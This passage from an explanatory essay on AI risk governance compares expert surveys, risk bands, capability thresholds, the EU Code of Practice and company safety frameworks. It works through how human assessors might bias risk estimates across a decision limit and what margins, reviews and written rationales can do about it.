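Other disagreements come from a lack of evidence. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about risks such as misalignment and power centralisation, which have no historical base rates, than about risks with precedents, such as cybercrime. Estimates also depend on which experts are surveyed. People who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

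### Whether discussion removes error or dissent

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, which CARMA's team procedure also borrows from. Their experts answered anonymously over three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, the experts saw charts of the previous answers and one another's written comments, and could revise their estimates.

The method can remove errors. An expert who thought that "catastrophic" began at $10 billion could learn from the comments that it began at $100 billion, and lower an estimate that was too high. But dissent can also be lost if an expert with an unusual view moves towards the middle of the chart just because so many others are there. Anonymity reduces the pressure to conform but doesn't eliminate it. Moving towards the group can still be reasonable, because the considered views of a hundred specialists are evidence.

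The range could also narrow without anyone changing their mind if experts with unusual views were more likely to drop out. Of the 272 experts, 58 did not complete all three rounds. The survey software may have limited any narrowing, because it filled in each expert's earlier answers, which made it easy to leave them unchanged.

A narrower range in the last round is therefore weak evidence that the panel became more accurate. Organisers could learn more by publishing each expert's first and last estimates with the reason for any change. A change that follows a corrected definition or a new fact probably removed an error. If an expert changed an estimate after seeing only the chart, the organisers should keep the original as well. They could also ask a few questions that can be checked within a year, such as total losses from cybercrime, and see which round's estimates were closer.

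Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, might resolve what their own method could not. The Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar in a 2024 study that paired people concerned about AI risk with sceptics.

A simple calculation suggests why it is hard for such discussions to bring two camps together. If someone's estimates are consistent, they can't expect new evidence to raise or lower their estimate on average. A sceptic at 0.1% must therefore think there is at most a 0.5% chance of ever reaching 20%, since a higher chance would by itself put today's estimate above 0.1%. Someone who starts at 20% can consistently think there is up to an 80% chance of eventually agreeing with the sceptic. Moving the sceptic to 20% also takes evidence that is about 250 times as likely if the disaster is coming as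 if it is not, which a few weeks of argument about familiar evidence will rarely provide.

### Publishing every expert's band

A panel that uses bands can still show disagreement by publishing how many experts chose each one. If ten experts chose the 0.1% to 1% band, none chose 1% to 10%, and ten chose above 10%, readers would see that the panel was split into two camps. The counts take one line of a report and don't require anyone to defend a precise number. They also work for small teams, for which CARMA's report card would show only the highest estimate.

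Hanania describes a chart of 2022 survey results in which experts' estimates were spread roughly evenly from 0.1% to 100% on a logarithmic scale. About a third of the estimates were therefore between 0.1% and 1%, a third between 1% and 10%, and a third between 10% and 100%. Reporting the count in each band would show readers that the field had no consensus, which an average could not show.

Counting the experts in each band would still put those at 10% and 95% together unless the designers split the top band. Asking people to choose a band may also change their answers. At a public event at Harvard, the median answer to a version of the AI Impacts question was in the 40% to 60% bin, compared with 5% among the researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to the self-selected audience, but mentions the bins as another possible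 cause. Asking for a number first and sorting the answers into bands afterwards would be safer.

Counting the experts in each category also doesn't help when the categories have no defined boundaries. In the Cybernews survey, 30.4% of researchers called it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% called it somewhat plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Two researchers who chose "very plausible" could have meant probabilities as far apart as those given by the members of Kent's board.

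### Whether 2% and 17% call for the same policy

The commenter on Hanania saw little practical difference between a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction because, in either case, they would want to cut the risk by a few orders of magnitude.

The argument is convincing for cheap precautions. A safety test that costs $10 million is worth requiring whether the risk of extinction is 2% or 17%. The argument fails when a precaution does enough harm. Suppose a government could halve the risk of extinction by delaying the most powerful AI systems for ten years, but without the delay, AI would have prevented 200 million deaths from disease in that time. At 17%, the delay prevents 680 million expected deaths and is clearly worth it. At 2%, it prevents 80 million, fewer than the 200 million AI would have prevented. The two are equal at 5%. This calculation counts only people alive today, and someone who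 also cares about future generations might want the delay in both cases.

Another comment on the article questions whether the benefits should count for so much. In many of the futures where humanity survives, AI never becomes superhuman and so doesn't cure all diseases. If there is only a 20% chance that AI becomes powerful enough to prevent those 200 million deaths, the expected deaths from the delay are at most 40 million. The delay is then worthwhile at both 2% and 17%.

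But the difference can matter again when the budget is limited. Suppose a government can fund either AI safety or protection against engineered pandemics, that each programme would cut the risk it targets by a tenth, and that the extinction risk from pandemics is 5%. The pandemic programme removes 0.5 percentage points of risk. The AI programme removes 0.2 points if the AI risk is 2% and 1.7 points if it is 17%, so the government should fund the pandemic programme in the first case and the AI programme in the second.

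The argument is even weaker for the camps that put the risk at 0.1% and 20%. The ten-year delay would prevent 800 million expected deaths if the risk is 20%, but only 4 million if it is 0.1%, which is less than even the lower estimate of the harm the delay would do.

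## Decisions triggered by a risk band

An organisation can decide in advance what it will do about a risk in each band. For example, it might accept any risk below 1 in 10,000, require safeguards for one between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, refer one between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 to its board, and stop work if the risk is higher. Deciding early makes it harder to excuse a high risk after years of work on a product. But it also gives people a reason to care which side of a band's boundary an estimate falls on.

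### Three regions of tolerability

The UK's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, sorts risks into three regions. Nothing can justify a risk in the top region. In the middle region, an operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A risk in the bottom region is low enough to accept without further measures. Ziosi and colleagues give the limits that the UK nuclear industry uses for the risk of death:

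| Risk per plant each year | Region | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable | Reduce the risk or stop |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10,000 | Tolerable if ALARP | Make every reasonably practicable reduction |
| Below 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable | Nothing further |

The middle region spans two tenfold bands and makes the change in an operator's duties at each edge less abrupt. An operator who cuts a risk from 1.1 in 10,000 to 0.9 in 10,000 can run the plant but still has to look for further reductions. Under a rule with a single limit, the same small cut would end the operator's duty to reduce the risk.

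A regulator couldn't copy these limits unchanged for AI. Under them, a 1-in-2-million yearly chance of human extinction would count as broadly acceptable, although it means 4,000 expected deaths a year. Limits for AI would have to become stricter as the possible harm grows, as aviation limits do. They would also need a different exposure unit, because a plant-year has no obvious equivalent for a model that runs as thousands of copies.

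### Risk bands and capability thresholds

AI companies mostly tie their decisions to capability thresholds instead of risk bands. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, such as break into a well-defended company network without human help. The likelihood of harm, which a risk band describes, also depends on who uses the model and what could stop them.

Suppose a model has a dangerous capability, one user in 10 million would try to misuse it each year, and 1 in 100 attempts would cause a disaster. If 100 million people use the model, the expected number of disasters is 0.1 a year. If the developer limits access to 1,000 people who are no more trustworthy than anyone else, the expected number falls to 0.000001 a year, which is five orders of magnitude lower, even though the model's capability is the same.

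Developers can test a capability directly, whereas a risk estimate also requires guesses about attackers. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, but note that it avoids the compounding uncertainties of likelihood estimates. They also cite *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which argues for thresholds defined by likelihood and impact.

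A developer can combine the two by setting a limit on risk and working out what level of capability would reach it. With 100 million users and a limit of 0.01 expected disasters a year, the model in the example would reach the limit if 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeded, and the developer could test for that success rate. If the number of users grew to a billion, the threshold would fall to 1 in 10,000, so the developer would need to revise it as the model spread. Ziosi and colleagues warn that capability thresholds often neglect such outside factors.

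### What the European Code requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk (roughly, a large-scale risk from the most capable models). Developers can report tenfold bands because the code accepts semi-quantitative estimates.

But these estimates don't have to trigger the decision. Developers must also define "systemic risk tiers" in terms of model capabilities, and can include risk estimates in the definition if they choose. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier that the model hasn't reached yet. For the risks that the Code singles out in an appendix, a probability band can supplement a capability tier but can't replace it. For some other risks, developers can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

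A developer can go ahead only if it judges each systemic risk, and the overall risk, to be acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Judging the overall risk is useful because many risks can each stay within a limit and still add up to an unacceptable total. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' own frameworks often leave out this judgement of overall risk.

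The Code sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. Each developer chooses its own criteria and must justify them, so two companies could assign the same risk to the same band and make opposite decisions. The Code is also voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can use other means to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and enforcement starts on 2 August 2026.

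### Tiers based on expected harm

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes tiers based on expected harm, each with responses that the developer specifies in advance. As an illustration, it suggests that a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. For relatively insignificant harm, the figures are 85% and 95%, so a 12% increase in expected harm could move a risk from acceptable to unacceptable.

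They want numerical estimates wherever possible, and think cybersecurity is a good candidate because it has established methods and incident reports. Where the error bars would be too wide, they recommend tiers based on scenarios. The top tier would mean that a harmful scenario had fully come true, and lower tiers that parts of it had appeared. If scenarios don't work either, they recommend that developers fall back on capabilities.

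The fallback avoids invented numbers, but some disasters may give no partial warning, in which case the lower tiers would never trigger a response. The memo also doesn't define how wide the uncertainty range must be to justify the fallback, so a developer that disliked a numerical result could call it too uncertain and switch methods.

A range is precise enough for a decision if it falls entirely on one side of the decision limit, however wide it is. If the limit is 1 in 1,000 (0.1%), an estimate between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000 is precise enough because the whole range is below the limit, even though it covers three tenfold bands. An estimate between 0.08% and 0.12% is much narrower, but the risk could be on either side of the limit.

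Caputo and colleagues also describe two ways to link tiers to safeguards. A regulator could require particular safeguards in each tier, or it could let developers choose any combination that reduces the risk to an acceptable level. The second option encourages cheaper safeguards, but it requires an estimate of how much each one reduces the risk. A developer could exaggerate those estimates too, so fixed requirements seem safer until the safeguards' effects can be measured well.

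### What companies have committed to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. No company stated the risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability, although several gave part of the answer:

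| Company | What it states | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | The probability it would accept |
| xAI | A misuse threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from certain attacks | The probability it would accept, and any limit for loss of control |
| Cohere | Likelihood and severity of harms, from "low" to "very high" | Numerical edges |
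| NVIDIA | A numerical risk score | A clear link to specific scenarios |

NVIDIA calculates its score as "likelihood x severity x observability". This is closer to semi-quantitative assessment than most of the other policies, but it has the problems described earlier with multiplying two scales, and the third scale makes the score harder to interpret. Observability presumably means how easily people would notice a problem. That matters for choosing safeguards, but including it means the same score could represent very different amounts of expected harm.

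Capability thresholds can be more exact. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is met when a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. An outsider with the right data could check whether the threshold had been met, but it doesn't specify a probability of harm. None of the companies sets a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.

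The scores measure what companies had written by late 2025, which may differ from what they do. The scores also involve judgment, and the evaluators' organisation, SaferAI, helped with the framework of G42, one of the companies studied. Readers can check the absence of stated probabilities more easily than the scores, by searching the documents.

Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors' models, so total risk can rise without any company crossing a limit. If each new model is 1.5 times as risky as the last, six releases raise the risk more than elevenfold. European transport regulators use a stricter comparison, which requires a new system to add no more risk than the existing state of the art.

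### Moving an estimate across an edge

Suppose a developer won't release a model with a 1% or higher chance of enabling a billion-dollar cyberattack in its first year. An assessor multiplies four guesses:

$$20\%\times30\%\times40\%\times50\%=1.2\%$$

The model fails. If the assessor lowers the second guess from 30% to 24%, the result is 0.96% and the model passes. Lowering each guess by a twentieth instead, so that 20% becomes 19%, gives 0.98% and is even harder to challenge. Nobody could show that the new guesses were wrong, because none of the original guesses was that accurate.

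An honest assessor may still favor a passing result by checking an unwelcome estimate more carefully than a welcome one. Suppose the threshold is 1%, the true risk is 2%, and the assessor is typically wrong by a factor of two. One estimate has about a 16% chance of falling below the threshold. If the assessor starts again whenever the estimate is too high, and the errors are independent, the chance of passing within three attempts is about 40%.

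The temptation to cut corners grows when there is more to lose by failing. In the car industry, for example, borderline scores can halve development work. Caputo and colleagues expect the pressure to be worst for the most advanced AI systems, which also present the most risk.

A regulator that receives many assessments could check whether estimates cluster just below the upper edge of a band. If estimates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 10% of those in the 0.1% to 1% band should be between 0.8% and 1%, so finding 30% there would be suspicious. This check needs the original numbers as well as the bands, and a single company may not produce enough assessments for it to work.

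A company can also keep the estimate and change the limit. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear justification. The European Code allows updates, but companies must explain them in a changelog and give regulators unredacted access to the new version within five business days.

The law can also discourage precise limits. Stelling and colleagues explain that in California, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A company can therefore reduce its risk of a fine by writing that it "may consider" stopping, a commitment it probably can't violate, instead of promising to stop at 1%. Regulators could remove this advantage by requiring every company to state a limit.

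### An estimate that straddles a limit

Suppose another developer uses these rules for the same kind of cyberattack:

- below 0.1%, release the model;
- from 0.1% up to but not including 1%, release it with extra safeguards;
- at 1% or above, don't release it.

The assessor's best estimate is 0.6%, with a 90% range from 0.15% to 2.4%. The range is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, and the errors follow a bell curve on that scale. By the assessor's own figures, there is about a 27% chance that the risk is above 1%. The decision depends on which number the developer compares with the limit:

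| Rule | Comparison | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Use the best estimate | 0.6% against 1% | Release with safeguards |
| Use the average of the distribution | 0.86% against 1% | Release with safeguards |
| Leave a threefold margin | 0.6% against 0.33% | Don't release |
| Use the upper end of the range | 2.4% against 1% | Don't release |

For studies of how much an AI model improves people's ability to do something dangerous, Raman and colleagues suggest comparing either the average or the upper end of the range with the limit. If the range includes the limit, they recommend a larger study to narrow it. Testing four times as many people would roughly halve the sampling error, but it wouldn't show how many attackers exist or whether they behave like the people in the study.

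The developer could also reduce the risk while it collects evidence. If limiting the model to vetted customers cuts the risk to a quarter, the estimate becomes 0.15%, with a range from 0.04% to 0.6%, all below 1%. If the developer is unsure of the size of the cut by a factor of two either way, the upper end rises to about 0.7%, still below 1%.

A 1% risk is not safe just because the model passes, so the developer should still monitor the model's use. The developer could offer it more widely if new evidence brought the upper end of the risk band for a general release below 1%.

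### Comparing the remedies

The simplest protection against biased estimates is to set the approval threshold below the risk limit. If the limit is 1% and the threshold is a third of that, an assessor can still get a model approved by lowering an estimate from 0.36% to 0.32%. Assessors would still be tempted to do this, but it would do less harm because the original estimate was also well below 1%.

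Caputo and colleagues recommend a larger margin when measurements are less accurate or the system is in a higher tier. Raman and colleagues want extra caution for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw them later. They suggest setting a capability threshold for these models about halfway to the level of a human expert. They also think some thresholds should be set without taking safeguards into account, since users can often get around safeguards.

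Using the upper end of the range automatically adjusts the margin to the uncertainty. If better evidence narrows the range in the example to between 0.4% and 0.9%, the model passes even though the best estimate is still 0.6%. This rewards developers for learning more, but an assessor could get the same result by being overconfident. Reviewers should therefore check how often the assessor's past ranges contained the right answer, at least where one is known. CARMA's rule of keeping a team's highest estimate is similarly cautious, but its result depends on the team's size as well as the evidence.

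For extinction, the upper end of the risk band may be so high that no model could pass. A developer might honestly give a range from 0.01% to 30%, and more testing might barely narrow it. Stopping could be the right decision, but it would result almost entirely from the choice to use the upper end rather than from the best estimate. Using the best estimate instead is an equally important choice in the opposite direction, and a developer that does so should explain why.

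Outside reviewers can catch errors that a margin can't, such as a route to harm that the assessor missed or a safeguard that the assessor counted twice. They should make their own estimate before they see the developer's, so that its number doesn't influence them. They should also be independent, since a developer that chooses and pays its reviewers can look for lenient ones. Caputo and colleagues think audits would make corner-cutting less likely but wouldn't eliminate it, and warn that companies could gain influence over auditors and regulators.

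Review also takes skilled staff. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter supported expanding the European Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people, in a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

A written rationale takes much less work. The European Code requires developers to explain why they consider the risks acceptable, what safety margins they used, and which foreseeable changes would invalidate the explanation. In the example with four guesses, a useful rationale would include the evidence for the 30% guess and a statement that a result of 1.2% fails. Anyone who later changed the guess to 24% would have to explain what they had learned.

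A rationale written after the decision is weaker, because a capable writer can find reasons for either number. The developer should record each guess and its evidence before multiplying the guesses, keep every later version, and give the full record to the reviewer. The developer could then easily defend an honest correction, and the reviewer would readily see a series of small changes that all lowered the risk estimate.
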